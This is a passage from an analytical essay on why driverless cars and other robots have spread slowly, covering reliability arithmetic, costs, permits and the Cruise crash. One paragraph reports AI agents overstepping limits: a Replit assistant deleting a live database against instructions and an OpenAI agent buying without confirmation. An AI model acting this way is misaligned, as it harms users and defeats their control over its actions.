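Its rivals are further off. *Media Monitor* reports that Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, is taking $200 deposits for a $20,000 home robot that it aims to deliver in 2028 or later and that still needs a major redesign. Tesla has begun making the first production-quality units of its humanoid, Optimus, but that doesn't show what the robot can do in a kitchen. Videos don't show this reliably either. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from humanoid makers in October and found only three, all from Figure, with a statement that the robot was acting on its own. None disclosed when a person was steering.

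This counts against the claim that home robots would arrive quickly because their mistakes do little harm, though the period Levine predicted hasn't ended. He also expected people to work alongside the robots at first, and every hour that an operator steers a NEO could produce the paired video and motion data that Goldberg says is missing. The later stage, in which robots do useful work on their own and learn from it, hasn't begun in homes.

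A robot's mistakes at home can be dangerous too. The standard H2 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, so it could injure a toddler if it fell on one. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks predicted that walking humanoids would remain too unsafe to be close to people unless engineers found new kinds of mechanical systems, and that robots' dexterity would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

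Levine's argument holds up best in warehouses. Ambi's sorters are one example. Another is the wheeled robots made by Robust.AI, Brooks's current company, which work across North America without remote operators. If one is going the wrong way, a worker takes hold of its handlebar and moves it. Pedestrians can't correct a robotaxi this way, which is one reason Waymo needs remote assistants.

### Driverless trucks

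If an orderly setting makes driving easy, highway trucking should be easier than city driving, as the truck company Kodiak AI claims. Its founder was still explaining the decision to put highway applications first in October, in FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). A highway has no traffic lights and hardly any pedestrians, and a truck may run the same route every day. Anguelov also called truck driving "less eventful" than driving on city streets. At the time, 85% of the data Waymo used to train its trucks to predict other vehicles' behaviour came from cars, which suggests that much of what a system learns in the city carries over to trucking.

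Driverless trucks have nevertheless arrived later than robotaxis. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that many truck start-ups failed in the early 2020s, and Waymo gave up its truck programme in 2023. In October 2026 driverless trucks on public roads were "still a rarity" (Herger, 2026, *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*). Aurora, the best-known American operator, had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June, while Waymo's cars had driven about 600 times as far.

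Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and expects them to bring in about $80 million a year, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. At its target of at least $2 a mile, each truck would drive up to 200,000 miles a year, roughly twice what one human driver covers. Aurora's revenue in the second quarter was only $2 million, and it lost $270 million. But FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the haulier Hirschbach intends to put 500 Aurora trucks into service in 2027 and 2028, and that Roush, which fits out the trucks, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

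The delay has partly physical causes. A truck at the American limit of 80,000 pounds, moving at 65 miles an hour, carries about 75 times the energy of a 5,000-pound car at 30 and needs some 160 metres to stop. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation in a city can usually stop and only delay the traffic behind it, but a truck that stops in a highway lane endangers the people behind it. Waymo's cars also had trouble on freeways, and Brooks attributes their withdrawal in May 2026 to a number of safety incidents. Highway driving is easier than city driving on average, but the worst highway miles are probably harder than the worst city miles.

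Trucks in mines do the same kind of work without the traffic. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, had driverless haul trucks working in a Chilean copper mine in 2008, a year before Google began its driverless car project. A mine's owner controls the roads and can train everyone who uses them.

### Six jobs compared

The table lists six jobs from easiest to hardest. The order is a judgement based on all five features together. Someone who considered only how harmful errors are would move household robots up and highway trucks down.

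| Job | Controls | Order of the surroundings | Contact | Cost of an error | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine haulage | Steering, power, brakes, tipping bed | Private roads, trained staff | Only in loading and tipping | Damaged trucks; few people nearby | Same routes, repeated all day |
| Warehouse robots | Wheels, or an arm and gripper | Flat floors, known layout | None for carts; constant for sorters | A dropped package | 22 years from Ambi's sorters |
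| Highway trucks | Steering, power, brakes, with a trailer behind | Standard lanes, few pedestrians, high speed | Avoided | Very high | 440,000 miles at Aurora; car data helps |
| City driving | Steering, power, brakes | Rules and markings, but cyclists, pedestrians and roadworks | Avoided | High | 271.3 million driverless miles at Waymo; human drivers to copy |
| Household robots | Often 16 joints or more | Clutter, stairs, children; no two homes alike | Constant | Low for laundry, high for lifting people | About one year in the largest set Goldberg knew of |
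| Surgery | Several fine instruments | Orderly room, but every body differs | Constant, with soft tissue | Very high | Recordings of surgeons; far fewer than of drivers |

Surgery comes last because it requires delicate contact and its mistakes can't be undone. Most surgical robots in hospitals are instruments that a surgeon controls from a console. CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon?* reports that Goldberg doubts humanoids will operate on patients within a few years, and that dexterity is one of his main reasons.

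The order mostly matches what has happened. Machines already work without a driver in mines and warehouses, robotaxis are spreading, and people still control the machines in homes and operating theatres. Highway trucks are the exception, since they lag behind driverless city cars even though highways are simpler than city streets.

The ranking is strong evidence that driving takes less physical skill than housework, so the lack of general-purpose household robots is no reason to expect progress on driverless cars to stall. But it doesn't explain why driving has taken Google and Waymo 17 years. Ambi could sell a sorter that drops one package in 200 and improve it while customers were using it, whereas Waymo had to make its cars far more reliable than that before it could remove the driver.

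## The view that driving is hard because of the reliability it must reach

In about 2014 a friend who worked on Google's driverless cars took Andrej Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. He then spent five years working on self-driving at Tesla, and the work was still unfinished when he left. In October 2025, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that it takes so long because a driver may fail only very rarely.

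Karpathy calls the work of making self-driving reliable a "march of nines". Each nine takes "the same amount of work", he said, so getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much as reaching 90% did, and getting to 99.9% takes that much again. He recalled two or three nines of progress in his time at Tesla, with more to go. A company can sell a product after the first nine or two if its failures do little harm, but a product whose failures do serious harm needs many more nines, so it arrives long after the first demonstration. Karpathy dates the first demonstrations of self-driving to the 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that could steer itself, so by his count the gap between demonstration and product has lasted about 40 years.

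Elon Musk had noticed the same gap long before. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he told Korosec (2015). The article's title, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, suggests that he still underestimated the gap.

Some people go further and argue that driving isn't unusually hard, because building a chatbot would look just as hard if its users were as strict. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 533,000 miles, which is 44 years of driving for someone who covers 12,000 miles a year. A person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would ask about 160,000 in that time. To match the driver, the chatbot could give only one bad answer in those 160,000, and no chatbot comes close. Companies sell chatbots anyway, because a user who gets a bad answer can ask again.

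Some evidence suggests that reliability improves slowly in other kinds of AI too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They measured, among other things, whether a model got the same result when it repeated a task, whether it coped with a reworded instruction, and whether its confidence predicted its errors. Over two years of model releases, accuracy improved a lot but reliability improved only a little. The scores run from 0 to 1, though, so they barely register improvements at very high reliability, where a step from 99% to 99.9% would raise a score by less than 0.01.

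### Counting the nines

A system that fails f times per mile has −log₁₀(f) nines of reliability. One serious failure every 1,000 miles is three nines, and one every 500,000 miles is 5.7, so getting from the first rate to the second means gaining 2.7 nines. If Tesla gained two or three nines in Karpathy's five years there, it gained 0.4 to 0.6 a year. At that pace, gaining 2.7 nines would take 4.5 to 6.75 years.

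Those failure rates are round numbers chosen for illustration. The US road safety agency's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (NHTSA, 2026) gives better ones for human drivers, counting 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles. Three rows of the table use its figures, and the other row uses Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

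| Failure | Human drivers have one every | Nines to gain, starting from one per 1,000 miles | Years at Tesla's old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 533,000 miles | 2.7 | 4.5 to 6.8 |
| Crash with an injury | 1.96 million miles | 3.3 | 5.5 to 8.2 |
| Crash with a serious injury (Waymo's cities) | 4.8 million miles | 3.7 | 6.1 to 9.2 |
| Fatal crash | 90.8 million miles | 5.0 | 8.3 to 12.4 |

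The last row overstates the gap, because it assumes a system that starts out killing somebody every thousand miles. About one in 170 police-reported crashes is fatal. If a system's crashes had the same mix of severity as people's, cutting all of them by 2.7 nines would bring it level with human drivers on every row. Small changes in the human record barely move the target. Road deaths per mile fell by about 8% in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, and that moves it by 0.03 of a nine.

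The starting point matters far more, and nobody outside the companies knows it. The nearest public figure for Tesla comes from a website where owners log their critical disengagements, the moments when they took over for safety. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, an analysis of those logs, puts the rate at about one every 1,950 miles in June 2026. Owners never find out which of those moments would have ended in a police-reported crash. If all of them would have, Tesla needs 2.4 more nines, which would take four to six years at its old pace. If one in ten would have, it needs 1.4 more, or about three years. If one in a hundred would have, it needs less than half a nine and could get there in about a year.

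The analysis estimates that there are about 2,700 critical disengagements for each major crash. But it calculates this from Tesla's claim of one major crash per 5.3 million supervised miles, on which owners had already prevented many crashes. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how the software would perform unsupervised.

A target stated in disengagements avoids this problem. The same analysis estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers when they were taking over about once in 30,000 city miles, which it converts to 48,000 miles on Tesla's mixture of roads. Tesla would need another 1.4 nines to match that. At its recent pace of one doubling a year, or about 0.3 nines, that would take about four and a half years. But Waymo's staff and Tesla's owners count disengagements differently, so this target is rough too.

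### What each nine costs

Past data offer a rough check on the claim that each nine takes the same work. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, when the safety driver takes over or the system disengages. Waymo reported one per 1,250 miles in 2015 and one per 5,000 in 2016, according to Automotive Fleet, a gain of 0.6 of a nine in a year. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* calculated that three more years of similar progress would bring the rate to one per 330,000 miles, but warned that this was highly speculative.

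The next year brought almost no improvement. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 5,595 miles for 2017 and one per 11,017 for 2018. By 2020 the figure was nearly 30,000 miles, less than a tenth of the extrapolated value. In 2021 it fell back to about 8,000, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported, a loss of more than half a nine in a year.

Waymo's software almost certainly hadn't become worse. In 2021 the company brought a new vehicle, the Jaguar I-PACE, to San Francisco and drove it 2.7 million autonomous miles there with safety drivers (Waymo 2022). *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* names both the new vehicle and the harder city as likely causes of the drop. A company that widens its operating domain can thus lose nines of reliability it had already reached and have to regain some of them.

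Tesla's progress has been just as uneven. In the owners' logs, version 10 of its software averaged 128 miles per critical disengagement, version 11 averaged 208, and version 12, in which Tesla replaced hand-written driving code with a single neural network, averaged 209. Version 13 reached 395, and version 14 has reached 1,950. That is a gain of 1.2 nines in about four years, more than half of it since version 13. The logs come from volunteers, and the figure for a new version can be far off when it is based on few miles. An early release of version 14 briefly showed 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement.

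Over longer periods, Waymo and Tesla improved at surprisingly similar rates, averaging about 0.3 nines a year. Waymo gained 1.4 nines between 2015 and 2020, and Tesla gained 1.2 in its four years. Karpathy's claim that each nine takes a constant amount of work holds as a long-run average, but it can't be used to predict the next year's progress, and the average is slower than the pace he remembers. At 0.3 nines a year, the 2.7 nines in the example would take nine years.

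It isn't obvious why each added nine of reliability should take the same amount of work. Engineers learn from failures, and each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so seeing the same number of them takes ten times as many miles. The work can stay the same only if the supply of miles, real or simulated, grows about tenfold for each nine. Waymo's supply did grow enormously, but a company whose fleet stopped growing would probably find each nine harder than the last.

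Each additional nine of reliability takes more miles to prove. In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" covers every police-reported crash, a clean record of that length shows, with 95% confidence, only that such crashes happen less than once in 127,000 miles. Showing that the robotaxis match the human rate of one in 533,000 miles would take 1.6 million miles without such a crash. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take 272 million miles without one, about as far as all of Waymo's cars had driven by the end of June.

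Even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it need not take the same amount of time. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a critical commentary on the interview, objects that Karpathy expects AI to progress about as fast in the next decade as in the last, even though spending has grown hugely and AI already helps to build AI. If that help extends to driving software, engineers could do the work for each nine in much less time.

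### Which miles count

The number of nines depends on the unit, and a mile is an arbitrary one. At 30 miles an hour, a system that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,200 in a mile, so a police-reported crash every 533,000 miles is 5.7 nines per mile, 8.8 per decision and about 5 per five-mile ride. Comparisons between cars and chatbots therefore mean little unless they state whether reliability is measured per answer, per ride or per mile. The choice of unit doesn't affect how much improvement is still needed, because it shifts the starting figure and the target by the same amount and leaves the gap at 2.7 nines.

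That works only if the early miles are like the later ones, and they often aren't. According to Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix that Waymo serves and 6.71 in San Francisco. Human drivers are therefore half a nine less reliable in San Francisco, which makes Waymo's setback in 2021 look less surprising.

The way people count crashes matters even more. Waymo's benchmark across all its cities is one injury crash every 265,000 miles, seven times the national rate in the table. Waymo leaves out freeways, counts each vehicle in a crash separately and adds an allowance for injuries that nobody reported to the police. Each choice is defensible, but together they shift the benchmark by 0.9 of a nine. A company that switched benchmarks could therefore appear to gain or lose around two years of progress at Tesla's old pace.

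Tesla's figures have the same weakness, because its owners choose where to use the system. Counting city driving alone, Fortune (2025) found 40 miles per critical disengagement on the owners' website in January 2025. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a hostile but detailed reading of the crash reports, Motorhead (2026) notes that the share of supervised miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Such a shift can worsen the average even while the software improves on every kind of road. A sounder method is to compare a car with human drivers on the same streets, as Waymo tries to do.

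### Cars that can stop and ask

A robotaxi that gets into trouble can notice this, stop, and ask a remote assistant for help. The arithmetic so far has left this out by treating every failure as a crash. Suppose a car meets something it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, and 99 times in 100 it recognises this and stops safely. It will then have a dangerous failure only once every 100,000 miles, a hundredth as often, even though its driving is no better.

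Waymo's service seems to depend heavily on remote help. The state data on rides, miles and remote help imply that a Waymo in California gets help roughly once every 200 miles, while crashes that injure someone happen about once every 1.5 million miles. Those rates differ by nearly four nines of reliability. Most of the requests would not have led to a crash, so remote help contributes fewer than four nines, but it very likely contributes something.

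A car that can call for help can therefore be less reliable at driving in general, but it must avoid crashes just as reliably. It also has to detect when it can't handle a situation, and a machine can be bad at that even when it is good at the task. Rabanser and colleagues call this quality predictability and list it as one of the two areas where AI agents most need to improve. They also note that a less capable system can be very reliable within its limits, which is a fair description of a Level 4 car. Calling for help works less well on freeways, where stopping is itself dangerous.

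### Who catches the mistake

How reliable a machine must be at a job depends largely on what happens between its mistake and the resulting harm. The table compares driving with four other uses of AI.

| Use | Who can catch the error | How soon | Cost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user | Seconds, if the user knows enough to notice | Usually wasted time, sometimes bad advice that someone follows |
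| Coding with a programmer in charge | The programmer, then automatic tests | Minutes to days, before release | A bug to fix later |
| Code that goes live without review | Tests and monitoring, then customers | Minutes to months, often after release | Anything up to lost or stolen data for millions of people |
| Medical imaging | The radiologist who reads the same scan | The same day, or months later through symptoms | A missed or needless treatment |
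| Driverless car | The car itself, or other road users | About a second | Injury or death |

Medical imaging shows that high stakes alone don't mean AI needs a long series of reliability improvements to match people. Radiologists who read screening mammograms miss roughly one breast cancer in eight. An AI system that missed one in ten, with a single nine of reliability, would already find more cancers than they do, though it would also have to avoid raising too many false alarms. Drivers make terrible mistakes too, but so rarely per mile that matching them takes much higher reliability.

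Supervised coding is the clearest case of a task that a few nines of reliability can transform. In the October interview, Karpathy said that AI agents couldn't yet do an employee's work because "they just don't work". Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that five months later Karpathy was leaving all the typing to them. This is consistent with the march of nines, because a programmer who reads and tests an agent's output can benefit from it even if it is often wrong, just as a Tesla owner can enjoy a system that needs the driver to take over every 1,950 miles. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of his later views, adds that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a machine can check reliably, because the checks give training a clear signal.

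The comparison changes when a coding agent works without a programmer. Karpathy thinks production software has the same reliability problem as driving, and that the harm from one bad line is "almost unbounded", because a security hole can expose the personal records of hundreds of millions of people. Patel suggested a yardstick of one human driving mistake every 400,000 miles, "or every seven years". Those two figures fit someone who drives 57,000 miles a year, such as a taxi driver. An ordinary motorist would take 33 years to drive that far. But Patel is still right that a coding agent would get through seven years of human work, and reach its one disaster, much sooner, because it writes so fast. Karpathy added that software might be the harder problem, because it involves thousands of different jobs and driving is only one.

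Agents have already failed this way. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of such agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an average success rate hides the catastrophic ones.

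Mistakes can also do serious harm in other tasks, and aviation has a stricter standard than driving. Rabanser and colleagues note that the American regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, whereas Americans have a fatal car crash about every three million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour. Driving differs from software in that a company has fewer ways to stop an error from causing harm. Engineers can run new code against thousands of tests, release it to 1% of users, monitor the results and restore the previous version if something goes wrong. Software can get several of its nines of reliability from this process, regardless of how good the agent that wrote it is. A car company can do similar tests in simulation, but it can't undo a car's turn into the path of a motorcycle.

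Karpathy's account therefore explains well why the first driverless rides took so long, but it explains less well what has happened since. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a July 2026 study by an institute that American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, which puts them half a nine ahead on the streets they serve. If reliability were the only obstacle, Waymo should have been able to spread through its cities as fast as it could buy cars. Karpathy himself said in 2025 that Waymo still ran so few cars because they weren't economical.

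## The view that cost, law and organisation set the pace

Karpathy's remark about cost fits a broader view that the quality of the driving no longer decides when driverless cars will become common. People who hold this view don't claim that driving is solved, but they say a company with a good enough car still has to make it cheap, find places to charge and clean it, get permission to run it and keep the trust of whoever granted it, and that all this takes longer than the remaining engineering.

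### Why useful technology spreads slowly

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that forecasters go wrong when they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A research idea needs 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype moves much faster and usually collapses. Deployment at scale, from a well-engineered product to mass use, typically takes 20 years or more for software, even though it costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware. A technology then needs over 50 years of continuous deployment to reshape the economy.

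Driverless cars are Brooks's main example of slow hardware. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He rode in one of Google's prototypes in 2012, and by 2026 he could hail a Waymo in San Francisco. The car still left him somewhere other than his house, after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

In *Deployment at scale takes decades* he also recalls a paper he published in 1985 on how a wandering robot can correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. A French team had come up with the same idea independently. The method took about thirty years to become practical, and drones and farm robots now rely on it.

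When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. But he chose the examples, and some hardware has spread much faster. More than half of American adults owned a smartphone six years after the first iPhone. Those people bought their own phones, which worked wherever there was a signal, whereas a robotaxi company has to pay for every car and prepare every city. His slow schedule therefore probably fits robotaxis better than technology in general.

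Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because an organisation has to start small, watch what happens and widen the use as evidence comes in. A more capable model would still need to be watched. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they accepted that advanced AI could transform society but still expected human and organisational change to set the speed.

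*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first" but argues that a slow start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. For driverless cars, this objection matters only if something later speeds up both car purchases and permits. Cheaper cars could speed up purchases.

### What a ride costs

A robotaxi company saves the driver's wage, but it has to buy and clean its cars and rent depots to park them in. Uber drivers cover these costs themselves by using their own cars, cleaning them and parking them at home.

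Waymo's new Ojai costs about $75,000 less to produce than the Jaguar it replaces, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*. Much of the saving comes from sensors. EV Magazine's *Meet the Ojai* reports that the Ojai has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, and that Waymo wants its driving hardware to cost less than $20,000 a car. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, an investor's analysis, gives Waymo's target for the whole vehicle as under $50,000. Added to the $75,000 saving, that target would imply that the Jaguar cost around $125,000.

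Each Waymo drives roughly 50,000 miles a year. If a car lasts five years, the Jaguar costs 50 cents per mile driven and the Ojai 20 cents. But a company earns money only on miles with a passenger, and Hubbard calculates that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. At the third-quarter rate, the Jaguar costs about 96 cents per mile with a passenger and the Ojai 38 cents.

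The share of empty miles grew because Waymo drove 18% more miles in the quarter while its rides fell by 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had outgrown demand in a weak summer, that cars were preparing new territory, or that the pause on freeways had left the cars badly spread out. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Weak demand would support the view that driving skill isn't the limit, since Waymo would have had more cars than it could fill. The freeway pause would count against that view, because Waymo had left the freeways over safety.

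Depots and staff add costs that are harder to see. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* reports that Waymo pays another company, Moove, to charge and maintain cars, and it estimates Waymo's total cost at about $1.40 a mile. No operator publishes how many people it employs per car. After an investigation of remote staff, US senator Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators".

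According to California's figures, Waymo's remote assistants dealt with 161,824 stops in the quarter, about 1,760 a day. Even at five minutes each, that is 147 hours a day, or about 18 eight-hour shifts, for about 44,000 daily rides. Waymo needs more people than that, because somebody has to be free whenever a car needs help, but remote assistance doesn't look like the cost that keeps fares up. Cleaners and mechanics may well cost more.

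Waymo's fares are still higher than Uber's, averaging $19.69 a ride against $17.47 in a comparison cited by SoftwareSeni's *Robotaxi business economics 2026*. The average ride in California covers 4.25 miles and needs about 8.2 miles of driving once the empty miles are included. At $1.40 a mile, that driving costs $11.40, which would leave Waymo about $8 a ride. The fares come from a particular area and set of trips, so this estimate is crude, but the margin is wide enough to raise the question of why Waymo isn't profitable.

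One answer is that most of Waymo's spending doesn't depend on the number of rides. Parameter's *Waymo deploys next gen robotaxis as company targets one million weekly rides* reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets", a group of businesses that includes Waymo, lost $7.51 billion in 2025. That would be nearly $290 for each of Waymo's current 26 million rides a year. Waymo is paying for engineers and new cities long before those cities bring in much money. Another possibility is that Sacra's $1.40 is too low. SarkariForms' *Waymo Burns $25B As Chinese Rival Cracks Robotaxi Profitability Code* reports that Waymo has never claimed to make a profit on each car.

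According to the same article, Pony.ai does make a profit per car in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, though not yet enough to cover its research and head office costs. Chinese operators pay less for their cars. Sacra puts the price of Baidu's at $28,000 to $30,000.

A large robotaxi fleet would be expensive even if each car were cheap. At Waymo's present mileage per car, a company would need about 660,000 robotaxis to drive 1% of American miles. At $50,000 each, they would cost $33 billion, twice what Waymo raised in February. With half of their miles driven empty, they would carry passengers for only 0.5% of American miles. Investors have spent more than $33 billion on AI data centres, but they would want to see a profit on each ride before funding such a fleet.

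### Permission to drive

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states decide who may drive them. Carmakers certify that their own models meet the federal safety standards, and the road safety agency, NHTSA, can check afterwards. Engineers wrote most of those standards decades ago, assuming someone would sit at the wheel. Waymo has avoided conflict with them by keeping the steering wheel in its cars.

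Zoox and Tesla have not, and they chose different ways around the rules. Zoox asked for an exemption, and on 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 cars a year commercially for two years. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) explains that Zoox had until then given its rides away and still needed state and local approval to charge for them. Amazon eventually hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year, four times the limit. Peter Kurdock, a lawyer for the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that Zoox had offered promises without supporting data.

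Tesla certified that the Cybercab already met every federal safety standard. It put the first few into commercial service in Austin on 3 September, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. In its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency asks how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without pedals or mirrors. Later that month, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026), the agency ordered Tesla to justify the certification under oath, with $139 million at stake. Tesla answered all 21 questions, but according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the public version of its reply contained no information.

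These disputes concern the car's equipment. There is still no federal standard for how well the software must drive. NHTSA has only begun to fund a three-year, $5 million project to prepare one, so for now the states decide whether a car is fit to carry passengers.

In California an operator needs permits from two agencies, one for the cars and one for the passenger service. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues the passenger permit, approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August 2026, and the first San Diego riders got in about three weeks later. This is a clear case of a permit setting the date, at least for the last step. According to SoftwareSeni, Tesla's robotaxis in the Bay Area run on a charter permit with employees aboard because Tesla doesn't hold a driverless permit.

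New York and Illinois block driverless cars outright, according to Sacra. The two states have nearly a tenth of the American population and two of the cities where a taxi business would do best. *Waymo starts free ride-hailing with new Ojai robotaxi* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that Waymo is still mapping Chicago because the Ojai can work in snow. The car may be ready for Chicago before the law allows it, though snow kept Waymo's earlier cars in warm places.

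### Cars that block ambulances

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and paramedics. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and ignored flares, smoke and traffic cones. In late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked a route that fire engines were using to reach a burning apartment building, according to local reports in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency told developers to bring solutions to meetings by the end of July.

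The letter has no legal force. *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's briefing (Fischer, 2026), notes that the letter names no company and sets no standard. A bill from Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, would add deadlines and penalties. Operators would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an area within two minutes of an official notice.

A car that drives into a fire scene has failed at driving. The letter calls the failure a "functional insufficiency" and denies that emergency scenes are rare or extreme cases. People who think law sets the pace could count the letter as regulation catching up with the industry, but some of the delay that regulators impose has a technical cause, and better software would shorten it.

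### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain passed a law on self-driving cars before it had much of a driverless service. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and makes an authorised company, rather than the passenger, responsible for how the car drives. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027, with small commercial pilots earlier.

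A company with an excellent driverless car could still find no market in Europe. The European Union approved common technical rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, but they limited each type to 1,500 cars a year and let member states decide where the cars may run. EV Magazine reported in 2026 that no European country had yet allowed driverless rides at commercial scale.

Chinese cities have moved faster with robotaxis, and the companies' results reflect it. AV Market Strategist's *Deep Dive* calculates that WeRide's revenue grew by 90% in 2025, to about $96 million. The national government has been more careful with cars that people buy. In March 2025, a crash in a car with driver assistance killed three students. That December, the government approved automated driving for only two of the nine carmakers that had applied, each on a few stretches of highway.

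Waymo, Baidu and Pony.ai all have working driverless cars, yet Europe has almost none on its streets, which supports the view that permission matters. But this doesn't show that permission is enough, since China's operators have supportive city governments and cheap cars, but their vehicles are also a tiny part of the country's traffic.

### How one crash ended Cruise

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was Waymo's closest American rival in 2023, with about 400 cars in San Francisco. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

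California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said Cruise had misrepresented the crash and that staff had first shown it a video without the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that the staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

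By then Cruise had stopped its driverless service nationwide, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors (GM) had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In December 2024 GM ended the robotaxi programme, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

Cruise's software did fail, and a better car would have stayed where it was, but the company might have survived that. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, which led to federal investigations, and Waymo kept its permits. In Cruise's case, the regulator stopped believing what the company said, and General Motors then had to decide whether to pay for a long recovery. No measure of miles between failures would have predicted this. A forecast made in the summer of 2023 of when San Francisco would have two large robotaxi fleets would have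 been wrong for reasons that had little to do with the average quality of the driving.

### Radiologists still have jobs

People who hold this view often cite radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would read scans better than they did. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, yet hospitals were short of radiologists, whose pay had risen.

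Several things kept radiologists in work. A doctor still has to take legal responsibility for reading a scan. Radiologists also advise other doctors and decide which scans a patient needs, and hospitals order more scans when they become quicker to read. A tool that does well in a laboratory can also do badly on a ward. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers tested one widely used product in 2021, it missed two-thirds of cases.

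The sepsis example is about reliability, and it fits Karpathy's account as well as this one. The rest of the parallel holds only in part. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, but a taxi driver's job is mostly driving, so software that drives well replaces most of it. The parallel does hold for responsibility and regulatory permission. A hospital that buys AI but keeps its radiologists saves little on wages, and a taxi company that buys Level 2 cars saves none because the cars still need drivers. In both trades, the large saving comes only from removing the person, which regulators allow last.

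### The 82,000 cars that Waymo didn't buy

Critics of this view argue that Waymo would have a much larger fleet if its technology had been ready. In 2018 it made deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but in August 2025 its commercial fleet had about 2,000 cars, less than 3% of that total. Nobody was refusing to sell it cars, and its parent company, Alphabet, had nearly $100 billion in cash and short-term investments.

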